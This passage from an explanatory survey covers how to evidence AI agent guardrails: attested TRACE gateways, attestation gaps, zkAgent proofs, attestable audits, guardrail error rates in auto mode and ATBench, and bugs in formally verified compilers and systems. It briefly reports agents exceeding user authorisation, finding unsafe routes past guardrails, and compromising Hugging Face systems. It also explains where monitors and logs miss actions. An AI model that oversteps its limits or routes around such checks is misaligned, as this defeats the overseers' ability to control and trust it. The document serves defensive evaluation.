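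According to AgenTrust, an ordinary software log cannot rule out that an administrator swapped the policy after approval, that malicious code flipped a decision in memory, or that someone with the signing key rewrote the log afterwards. Running the gateway in an enclave makes all three much harder, provided the hardware works as intended.

However, the gateway can produce records without blocking anything. It has three settings:

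- Enforcing mode, the default, blocks calls that the policy forbids.
- Advisory mode logs forbidden calls and lets them through.
- Silent mode evaluates the policy but neither logs nor blocks.

In advisory mode, a TRACE record could show the hash of a good policy even if the agent broke that policy on every call. The enforcement mode in the record therefore matters as much as the hash. AgenTrust's quick-start example uses advisory mode to make the first run easier.

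The gateway can also run in software mode on any computer, but its records then have a signature and no hardware proof. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026), the June version switched to software mode automatically if it found no suitable hardware. The later version refuses to start without it unless the operator has turned on developer mode.

The tool itself lies outside the enclave, so the record can show that the gateway approved a $40 refund request, but not that the refund tool then paid $40. Siddique describes extending attestation to the tool's server as future work. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) summarises further limits from the project's documentation. TRACE does not protect an enclave against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical or timing effects, and it does not record a model's internal reasoning.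 The documentation advises implementers to treat it as one layer of a larger security system. Mboizi adds that the evidence does not prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or legal.

### A system's state and its later actions

*On the Relationship Between Remote Attestation and Behavioral Evidence Recording* (Kamimura, 2026) separates two questions that are easy to confuse. Attestation addresses whether a system is in a trustworthy state, while a log addresses what the system did. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, so it presents one author's view and not an IETF position.

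Neither answer implies the other. A system can pass attestation in the morning and misbehave in the afternoon, and a compromised system can keep a tidy log of things that never happened. Having both kinds of evidence helps, but Kamimura lists several gaps that remain:

- An attacker could compromise the system just after the attestation.
- Nothing may link the log to the attestation, so somebody could pair a log with an attestation from elsewhere.
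- A trustworthy system could have a bug in its logging code.
- A system could pass attestation and still leave events out of its log.
- An attacker could compromise the logging system separately.

TRACE closes the second gap fairly well when the gateway runs in an enclave, because the enclave holds the key that signs the record. The time gap is harder to close. By default, cMCP treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours, so if someone exploited a bug in the gateway an hour after startup, the attestation could look normal for the rest of the day. A new attestation might not reveal the exploit either, because the measurement covers the code and policy the gateway loaded, not everything that later happens in its memory.

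Even a gateway that works perfectly can miss events, because it logs only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can issue gift cards by another route, those cards will not appear in the log, even if the log is intact. AgenTrust's documentation describes an experimental sandbox for confining the agent, presumably to close off such routes.

*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), another individual draft, proposes linking each signed action record to an attestation of the machine that produced it. Sokolov cautions that the link shows what kind of system made the report, but the action is still self-reported and nobody has independently observed it. For example, a payment record that ends in "success" still needs confirmation from the bank.

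### Proving the whole run

A more ambitious approach is to prove what the model computed. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to catch a provider that advertises one model and runs another, or that invents tool results. It produces a single zero-knowledge proof for an agent's entire run. This proof covers the model's computation and incorporates smaller proofs that each tool result came from an authenticated source or execution.

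Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and proving every step separately is very slow. zkAgent instead proves a single pass in which the model processes all of the finished text. For a 512-token run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or just under three and a half minutes in total, which is 767 times faster than the previous best system. Checking the proof took less than half a second. In a test on a real coding-assistant run, proving took about 100 seconds.

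These results weaken Jin and colleagues' objection that zero-knowledge proofs for AI models take too much computation, at least for small models. Most current agents use models far larger than GPT-2. ERC-8354 reduces the computation needed by proving only the evaluation of the rules, not the agent's model. If proofs of whole runs become practical, they could show which model acted as a guardrail even when another company hosts it.

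### Why people want these records

Such records are most useful when the parties do not trust each other. Siddique points out that access controls show whether a caller had permission, and that ordinary logs are only as reliable as whoever keeps them. Neither helps a customer, auditor or business partner who suspects the operator. If outsiders can check a record themselves, they have to trust fewer parties, although they still have to trust the hardware maker. This argument seems right, though Siddique's company has a commercial interest in it.

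Sokolov uses a payment to illustrate how a record could help in a dispute. A person authorises an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. When the agent pays, its record includes hashes of the authorisation, the payment instruction and the result. If the person later objects, an auditor can obtain the originals, check them against the hashes and compare them with the payment service's records. If the agent paid the wrong supplier, the payment was unauthorised even if the attestation is flawless, so Sokolov judges the attestation and the authorisation separately.

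ERC-8354 also lets an agent show its operator, or an operator show an auditor, that a particular policy refused a particular action. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for a fuller history that includes messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. Its aims include accountability and human oversight.

OPAQUE also cites a recent incident in which OpenAI agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. That is a good reason to keep better records. But OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, goes further, saying that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove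 what they actually did". With the current gateway, his claim holds at most for the calls that pass through it.

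## Attestable audits and the evidence that a guardrail works

The systems described so far can prove that a guardrail ran, but they don't measure how often it is right. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how an enclave can run a safety test on an AI model and produce a signed record of the score.

### Signing a test score

The design is for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The developer wants to keep the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret. The auditor wants to keep the test secret, because a developer who had seen it could train the model to pass. The procedure has five steps:

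1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the scoring code.
2. An enclave starts and publishes an attestation of its own software. After checking it, the developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test on the model and calculates a single overall score.
4. The enclave publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that links it to the hashes of the model and the test.
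5. When the developer later offers the model to users, another enclave loads it and stops if its hash differs from the audited model's. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

Schnabl and colleagues audited a language model, not a guardrail, but they expect the design to work for other AI systems, and many guardrails are themselves language models.

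A signed pass is better evidence than a proof that a check ran, because a bad model could have failed the test. How much better depends on the test: if the auditor asks 500 easy questions, a bad model can get an excellent score and the enclave will sign it. The questions are kept secret so that the developer can't train on them, which means users can't inspect them either and have to trust the auditor and the regulator to have chosen well.

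The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions, document summaries and ToxicChat. The enclave had no graphics processor and limited memory, so they compressed the model.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
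| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the ordinary processor without an enclave, compared with the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

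The signed toxicity score represents 12 toxic replies out of 500, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 4%. A small classifier labeled the replies as toxic or not, so the score includes that classifier's mistakes. Only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts were jailbreak attempts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, so the score mostly reflects how the model handles ordinary messages.

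Attested testing has since become more practical. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's proprietary models without seeing its weights, while Google could not see the test prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The tests ran in enclaves with graphics processors and used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. *Cove* provides reusable building blocks so that auditors need not design a new protocol for every audit, though the quality of each test still depends on whoever writes it.

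### One guardrail, several error rates

A guardrail's false-negative rate is the share of unsafe items it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe items it flags.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve commands before running them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. The first three rows of the table below come from that article, and the fourth comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The last row comes from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of a stress test, so it deserves less weight.

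| Test set | Size | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% | – |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Dangerous commands inserted into a user study | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Actions near the limits of the agent's permission | 253 | 81% | 19.8% |

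Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but the results probably vary mainly because the test items differed. The stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, whereas the user study used clearly dangerous commands. A false-negative rate therefore means little without a description of what the guardrail had to catch.

The 52 real actions come closest to everyday use, but the sample is so small that about nine misses is compatible with a true miss rate between roughly 8% and 30%. Anthropic also took the actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. There may be many of these, since people in Anthropic's user study caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to recognise, its real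 false-negative rate is higher than 17%.

### From chat messages to agent sessions

*ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) tested guardrails and general-purpose models on whole agent sessions. The benchmark contains 1,000 synthetic sessions, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns each. In one unsafe session, a hidden instruction leads the agent to skip a verification step and post an unchecked summary to the messaging platform Discord. Each model classified each finished session as safe or unsafe. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

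| Model | Type | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Guardrail | 96.2% | Under 1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 99.6% | Under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guardrail | 69.1% | About 17% |
| AgentDoG | Guardrail trained on agent sessions | 11.1% | About 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 12.9% | About 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 29.0% | About 18% |

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe items in ToxicChat, but here it caught less than 4%. Qwen3Guard, whose family also did well on ToxicChat, caught about two unsafe sessions out of 497. Both were built mainly to classify harmful text, so they may apply their own definition of "unsafe" fairly well and still miss an agent that skips a verification step in polite language. In Jackson's terms, their specification does not cover the requirement that the agent complete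 that step.

AgentDoG misses far fewer unsafe sessions but flags about three in five safe ones, and that many false alarms would make it exhausting to use. The test also used completed sessions, so it does not show whether a guardrail would have detected the danger in time to stop it.

Li and colleagues compared their results with those on R-Judge, an older benchmark. AgentDoG judged 91.8% of R-Judge's sessions correctly but 64.0% of ATBench's, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 69.0%. It isn't obvious which benchmark is the better guide, because R-Judge uses records of real agents, while ATBench has longer sessions and many more tools. Human raters gave ATBench 4.09 out of 5 for realism, but Li and colleagues caution against assuming that its sessions are distributed like those of deployed agents.

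### Labels, thresholds and familiar data

A test also depends on correct labels. Human reviewers checked every session in ATBench before its release and changed five of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Errors on that scale hardly matter when guardrails miss 10% or more, but if five labels in 1,000 are wrong, the test cannot reliably distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. People also found it much harder to agree on what had gone wrong in a session than on whether it was unsafe. In a separate study, they agreed on the type of failure 67.3% of the time.

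Many guardrails score each item and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unsafe items but flags more safe ones. Auto mode involves a similar tradeoff between its two stages. The fast first stage, which Anthropic instructed to lean towards blocking, missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. The second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, which reduced false positives to 0.4% but raised false negatives to 17%.

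If developers choose a threshold by looking at the test results, the threshold will partly fit the quirks of that test, and the reported error rate will probably be too low. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions it later reported on, so the true error rate may be higher than the 17% it reported. A later test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, partly avoided this problem. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of attacks to use in improving the classifier and withheld another. The improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and its false-negative rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) takes another precaution by using one fixed threshold for all the datasets on which it tests detectors.

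Even an untouched test set can overstate a guardrail's performance if it comes from the same sources as the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple detectors on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and measured their AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. One detector had an AUC of 0.997 on new prompts from the datasets used in training. When Fomin excluded each dataset from training in turn and tested the detector on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. For one dataset, accuracy differed by 25 percentage points between the two tests.

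Fomin found that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Because some datasets contained only attacks and others only harmless text, a detector could score well by labelling anything that looked like an office email as safe. People who use a guardrail at work are in effect giving it a new dataset.

### New settings and longer sessions

The format of the data can matter as much as the subject. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on 2,000 medical, legal, financial and programming examples, and separately on prompts in altered formats. One alteration puts the prompt inside JSON, a format many tools use for their output. Such changes mainly cause false positives, because the detectors have learned to associate certain formats with attacks. This is a particular problem for agents, which frequently read tool output.

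Moving a guardrail within the same system can also change its error rate. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that act through a physical or simulated body, such as a household robot. Llama Guard gave false alarms 2.68% of the time when it checked what the agent perceived and 18.39% of the time when it checked the agent's plan, probably because verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. ATBench is entirely in English, so its error rates don't show how guardrails perform in other languages.

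*Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues, points out that most safety benchmarks score only the final output or end state, although many violations happen partway through. An agent can read files it has no permission to open and still return a harmless answer. Anthropic found that auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had run. That is encouraging, but each of those commands was clearly dangerous on its own. Harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps is harder to notice.

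Some results leave out one of the two error rates. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that its guardrail caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous sessions in an outside dataset. Because that dataset consists mostly of anomalous sessions, the researchers report only recall, on which a guardrail that flagged every session would have scored 100%.

### Zero failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose an auditor tests a guardrail on 1,000 independently chosen unsafe actions and it blocks them all. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The auditor can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, the guardrail would fail about 3,000 times over a million actions of the same kind. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

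This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other content could hijack its agents. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. If all 720 were independent, the upper limit for a model's failure rate would be about 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeats of a scenario always turn out the same way, there were only 72 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 4%. The right figure is probably in between.

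The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the guardrail had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

The bound also applies only to actions like those in the test, so a thousand successful tests on refunds set no limit on failures with gift cards. It does not hold against an attacker either, because a failure rate is an average over many actions, and an attacker can search for one that works and repeat it. A guardrail that misses one in a million unsafe actions in ordinary use could fail every time against someone who has found an action it misses. Trajectory Labs' attackers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, so the test did not measure what they could have achieved by adapting to the newer ones. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which researchers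 adapted their attacks to twelve recently published defences and got past all of them.

### What imperfect checks can still do

Anthropic argues that a guardrail can be valuable without being flawless, and that it should be compared with whatever people would use instead. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In the user study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their normal prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and people may take less care in a test environment than with their own files, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

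Developers can also layer several checks. Two checks that each miss 10% of unsafe actions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent and either check can block an action. If both miss the same actions, they will still miss 10%.

In Anthropic's figures, the testers were less likely to catch a command if the classifier had also missed it. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%), presumably because some commands look harmless to both. Adding human review to the classifier would have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110.

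Checks are less likely to fail on the same input when they use different information. Auto mode has one check that scans tool output for hidden instructions and another that evaluates the agent's actions. The second check receives only the user's messages and the tool calls, so text from a malicious web page that misleads the agent cannot reach the check directly. Two guardrails trained on the same datasets may well have learned the same shortcuts.

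When developers combine two checks so that either can block an action, the system misses less but raises more false alarms. Auto mode's classifier blocks an action only if both of its stages agree, so adding the second stage increased the number of misses.

An agent may still fail to complete tasks safely when a guardrail blocks most of its unsafe actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another, of agents that handle transactions, a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. That finding comes from a single study, and the review gives seven of the field's nine main claims its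 lowest certainty rating.

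## Early bug counts in verified software, from CompCert to distributed systems

Formal verification could offer much stronger evidence than a test score for a check with a precise specification. Existing verified software shows how this works in practice. Two early studies searched such software for bugs and recorded where each one was.

### What CompCert's theorem says

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one without warning, and reading the source code would not reveal the problem. CompCert, first released in 2008, is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. Most of the work went into the proof. Ringer and colleagues report that the compiler itself made up only 13% of the original version's roughly 35,000 lines.

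Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain the theorem in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. If CompCert successfully compiles a program that does nothing the C standard leaves undefined, the resulting assembly code (processor instructions in symbolic form) has the same observable behaviour as the source. In *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, Monniaux and Six (2021) describe observable behaviour as a sequence of events, mainly calls to functions outside the program. CompCert may reorganise the calculations between these events as long as the events stay the same.

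CompCert's theorem does not apply to a C program with undefined behaviour, such as one that reads past the end of an array. Nor does it apply when CompCert stops with an error, because there is no output to compare with the source. The theorem also covers only part of compilation. It starts from CompCert's internal representation of the program, which partly unverified code builds from the programmer's source text. It ends with a list of instructions in memory, which unverified code prints as text for other tools to turn into machine code.

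### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They used it as follows:

1. Csmith writes a program that ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables.
2. Several compilers translate the same program.
3. The test software runs each translated version and compares the checksums.
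4. If one version prints a different number from the others, its compiler probably has a bug.

Generating suitable programs is the hard part. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and another 52 cases where a compiler may choose between several behaviours. A random program that depends on any of these could give different results even if every compiler were correct. Csmith generates only programs that have a single correct result.

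Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. Of the bugs that the researchers could locate, 49 of 66 in GCC and 75 of 159 in LLVM were in the middle end, the part of a compiler that rewrites programs to make them more efficient.

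CompCert also had bugs, including six that produced wrong code. All six were in its unverified front end, which reads the C text and works out each value's type. One test program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the code CompCert produced evaluated it as false, apparently because it compared the two as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into a very large number.

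Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction holds only a 16-bit number, but the model omitted this limit. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction with a number that didn't fit, and the proof still held. The assembler, a separate program that turns assembly code into machine code, rejected these instructions, so they never ran. The researchers also found a few crashes.

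Csmith found none of the middle-end bugs in CompCert that it had found in all the other compilers, even after about six years of processor time. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error. By then, CompCert's main developer, Xavier Leroy, had extended the proof to cover the tricky number conversions in the front end, partly in response to these bug reports.

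Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through each of two CompCert releases from 2013 and found no miscompilations. The second run tested inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining is a plausible place for mistakes, since it takes about 560 lines of code and its proof about 2,100, according to Monniaux and Six. But GCC and LLVM's C compiler, Clang, did almost as well with their optimisations turned off, producing one error between them in the two runs. Regehr expected them to miscompile a few programs in a million with optimisations on. On this evidence, the main benefit of the proof is that CompCert can optimise code without introducing errors.

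In a comment on Regehr's post, Leroy added that Csmith had found several cases where CompCert stopped with an internal error. These were real bugs, but they were consistent with the theorem, which covers only successful compilations.

### Where CompCert's later bugs came from

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed CompCert's trusted computing base and the bugs people had found in it, covering the official releases and two modified versions. None of the bugs were in the verified parts.

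Two of the bugs came from the front end's rules for interpreting C. In one, a program had two arrays called t, an outer one with three items and an inner one with four. The C standard says that a size calculation in that position should use the inner array, but CompCert used the outer one and got 3 instead of 4.

A few other bugs were in the formal models of processor instructions. One of the modified versions targets a processor with a special memory read that returns 0 if the address is invalid. The formal model did the same, and the proofs went through. But the model treated any address outside the program's own data as invalid, whereas the processor works with larger blocks of memory and may return whatever is stored at such an address. An optimisation that relied on getting 0 could have passed the proof and produced wrong code.

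Most of the bugs were in the last stage, where unverified code expands some operations into several processor instructions and prints everything as text. In one case, the verified part correctly chose the instruction "nand", but the printer wrote "and", which gives the opposite result. Programs rarely need that instruction, so nobody noticed the bug until someone compiled randomly generated programs. Another bug, in an operation that copies blocks of memory, affected four types of processor and produced wrong code without any warning. Monniaux and Boulmé blame tedious work, the large number of cases, the lack of systematic testing across them, and the need to keep two files consistent by hand.

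Specialists in proof software tend to worry about the proof checker, code translation and axioms (statements accepted without proof). Coq, which checks CompCert's proof, has had about one critical bug a year. Like Ringer and colleagues' pattern-matching example, CompCert relies on an unverified translator from Coq's language to OCaml. It also relies on axioms that connect the verified code to outside code. Monniaux and Boulmé found no CompCert bug that came from the translator or these axioms. They also think it very unlikely that someone would accidentally trigger a bug in the proof checker and "prove" a false statement without noticing anything wrong.

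Bugs have kept appearing in similar places. Notes from AbsInt, which sells CompCert, list a mistake in the model of a number conversion on RISC-V processors (AbsInt's *CompCert v3.11*) and errors in the front end's handling of one type of C statement (AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*). According to CompCert's website, a 2021 release extended the verified part to cover bit fields, a compact way of storing small values. Despite such bugs, CompCert qualified in March 2026 for use with critical flight software on ATR 42/72 aircraft.

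A newer verified compiler had a similar problem. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a version that stored values in a register (one of the processor's small storage slots) that macOS reserves on ARM processors. A test exposed the bug when a program's output differed from that of a reference version. According to the paper, an effort based only on proofs could easily have missed it.

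### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system consists of several computers that work together over a network. Some distributed systems keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service can continue when one fails. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. These protocols are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and a server can crash at any moment.

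Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it under simulated network and disk faults, and checking whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others. They call glue code the "shim layer".

| Location | Bugs | Systems | Effect |
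|---|---|---|---|
| Glue code | 11 | Verdi (8), Chapar (3) | Nine made servers crash or hang |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet (1), Chapar (1) | A faulty program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet (3) | Two let incorrect programs pass as verified, and one stopped the prover from running |

One sentence in the paper mentions four bugs in verification tools, but the paper lists only three, the number needed to reach the total of 16.

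Verdi's glue code, for example, had a bug in how it saved data. The proof assumed that a server would recover everything it had saved before a crash. After every 1,000 events, the glue code wrote a snapshot of the server's data to disk and cleared the log of recent changes. But it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between these two steps could destroy the data. The remedy is to keep the old snapshot until the new one is complete.

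Chapar's verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its glue code sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one. A user might then see the reply to a message but an outdated version of the message itself. Other glue-code bugs came from the way servers read requests. Verdi crashed if it received only part of a request, and it could also parse a single request as several commands.

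One of the 11 is an awkward fit for this category. A Verdi server crashed while running code generated from a verified function that lists the entries another server has missed. If the other server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up its available memory. The proof showed that the function would compute the right list but did not cover how much memory it would need. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a glue-code bug because it arose in the software that runs the generated code.

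The specification bug in IronFleet concerned repeated requests. A client that gets no reply will often resend its request. If the request was to add 1 to a counter, the server should do so only once. IronFleet's code checked for repeats, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A developer could therefore have broken this feature by mistake without the proof failing.

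IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug. They said that their definition of correct behaviour had never included the guarantee, that they already knew about the omission, and that the application using IronFleet could filter out repeats itself. They added a comment to the code in response. Either way, an application developer who expected the guarantee would have been relying on something nobody had proved.

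The other, simpler specification bug was in a Chapar test program meant to check that whenever a user could see a post, the photo uploaded before it was also there. The program checked the post twice and never checked the photo, so it could not fail.

The worst of the tool bugs could make verification meaningless. IronFleet's build tool ran a verifier on each file and read its report to decide whether the proof had succeeded. The verifier relied on a separate program, the prover, to do the reasoning. If the prover crashed, the first line of the report still showed no errors, and the crash appeared only after it. The build tool read only the first line, so it treated the crash as a success and would accept any program, including one that asserted something false.

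The IronFleet software package also contained incompatible files that made the prover crash on startup, which is how the researchers discovered the problem. The process counted a report with no errors as a completed proof. The verifier's logical core caused neither this bug nor the other one that let incorrect programs pass.

### Why the remaining bugs were at the edges

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none in more than eight months. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems in everyday use. Of the 555 bugs in the sample, 12 were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one.

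The researchers' explanation is that a verified property fails only if there is a mistake in the code and another in the specification or verifier that happens to hide it, whereas one mistake is enough in glue code. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and the researchers found no glue-code bugs in it.

In both studies, proofs removed almost all the bugs of the kinds they covered, even in optimisers and protocols, where ordinary developers often make mistakes. The remaining bugs were mostly in small pieces of code around the proofs or in the descriptions the proofs relied on. The parts where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs typically have only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base.

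That makes them practical to test. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests might do less well on a new system.

Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing bug totals for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified systems are far larger, have many more features and have been through years of heavy use. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the paper, objected that verification should be compared with other methods of checking software, given the same resources. Neither study made that comparison. If a team had spent the effort behind CompCert's proof on testing an ordinary compiler, it might also have removed many bugs.

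A more recent experiment at least compares two programs that do the same job. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified program that checks proofs inside an operating system kernel. Its developers ran it and an unverified checker on about 64 million deliberately altered inputs. The verified checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same tests exposed five numbered bugs and several other failures in the unverified one. The experiment did not compare what the two programs cost to build.

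### What the counts could have missed

Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes is a small sample, and the developers dispute one of the bugs. Where the bugs were found also partly reflects where the researchers looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded faults in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, and they acknowledge that their results could under-represent parts of the trusted computing base. Their study cannot show that those parts are safe, and later cases include hardware behaviour outside the formal model and bugs in widely used verified libraries.

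Csmith's coverage was also limited. In 2011 it could not generate programs with text strings, decimal (floating-point) numbers or recursion, and its creators aimed it mainly at the middle end. This made it well suited to testing CompCert's optimisations, but it would have missed other kinds of bugs, such as the floating-point mistake in the RISC-V model.

Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a random tester's biases eventually stop it from finding new bugs, even when the compiler still has some. After Csmith had apparently reached this point with GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) traces one wrong-code bug in GCC to 2006 or earlier, so the bug was probably present throughout Csmith's three years of testing. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM from 72 hours of testing, 48 of them triggered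 by programs that compile. Csmith's failure to find wrong-code errors in CompCert is therefore good evidence mainly because CompCert's proof gives an independent reason to expect few.

Some mistakes also have no effect until somebody changes the software. Monniaux and Boulmé describe several errors in CompCert's lists of which registers certain operations overwrite. The errors apparently did no harm, because CompCert never kept anything important in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that kept important values there, proved it correct and still had a compiler that produced wrong code. Tests that compare a program's output with the right answer cannot detect such an error before the change is made.

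Both studies looked at software whose developers wanted it to be correct. Monniaux and Boulmé consider Coq's bugs a minor risk partly because CompCert's developers would not deliberately exploit one. Fonseca and colleagues note that the correctness of verification tools matters more if the programmer is an adversary. The dishonest agent developers that Jin and colleagues worry about would have a reason to look for such bugs, so the good record of proof checkers is less reassuring in the case of agents.

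## Hardware assumptions in seL4, verified enclaves and attestation

A proof about software assumes a mathematical model of the processor, and the physical processor can differ from that model, as happened with CompCert. Claims that an operating system or an enclave isolates programs from each other depend heavily on such models, because attackers look for behaviour that the models omit.

### What seL4's proofs cover

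seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system kernel that leaves jobs such as storing files to ordinary programs. It controls which memory each program can use, so that a faulty or hostile program cannot damage the others. By 2023 its proofs ran to well over a million lines, according to Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*.

The central seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. For some processors, automatic tools also check the compiled program against the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that the kernel enforces integrity (programs cannot change data without permission) and confidentiality (they cannot learn secrets without permission).

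To define confidentiality, the researchers compare two runs of the system that start identical except for a secret held by one program. If another program sees the same things in both runs, it has learned nothing about the secret. A system can match its specification and still leak the secret. Buckley and colleagues describe a specification that lets a random-number function return any integer. A function that returns somebody's secret number satisfies it. seL4's developers therefore removed this kind of freedom from everything in the specification that programs can observe.

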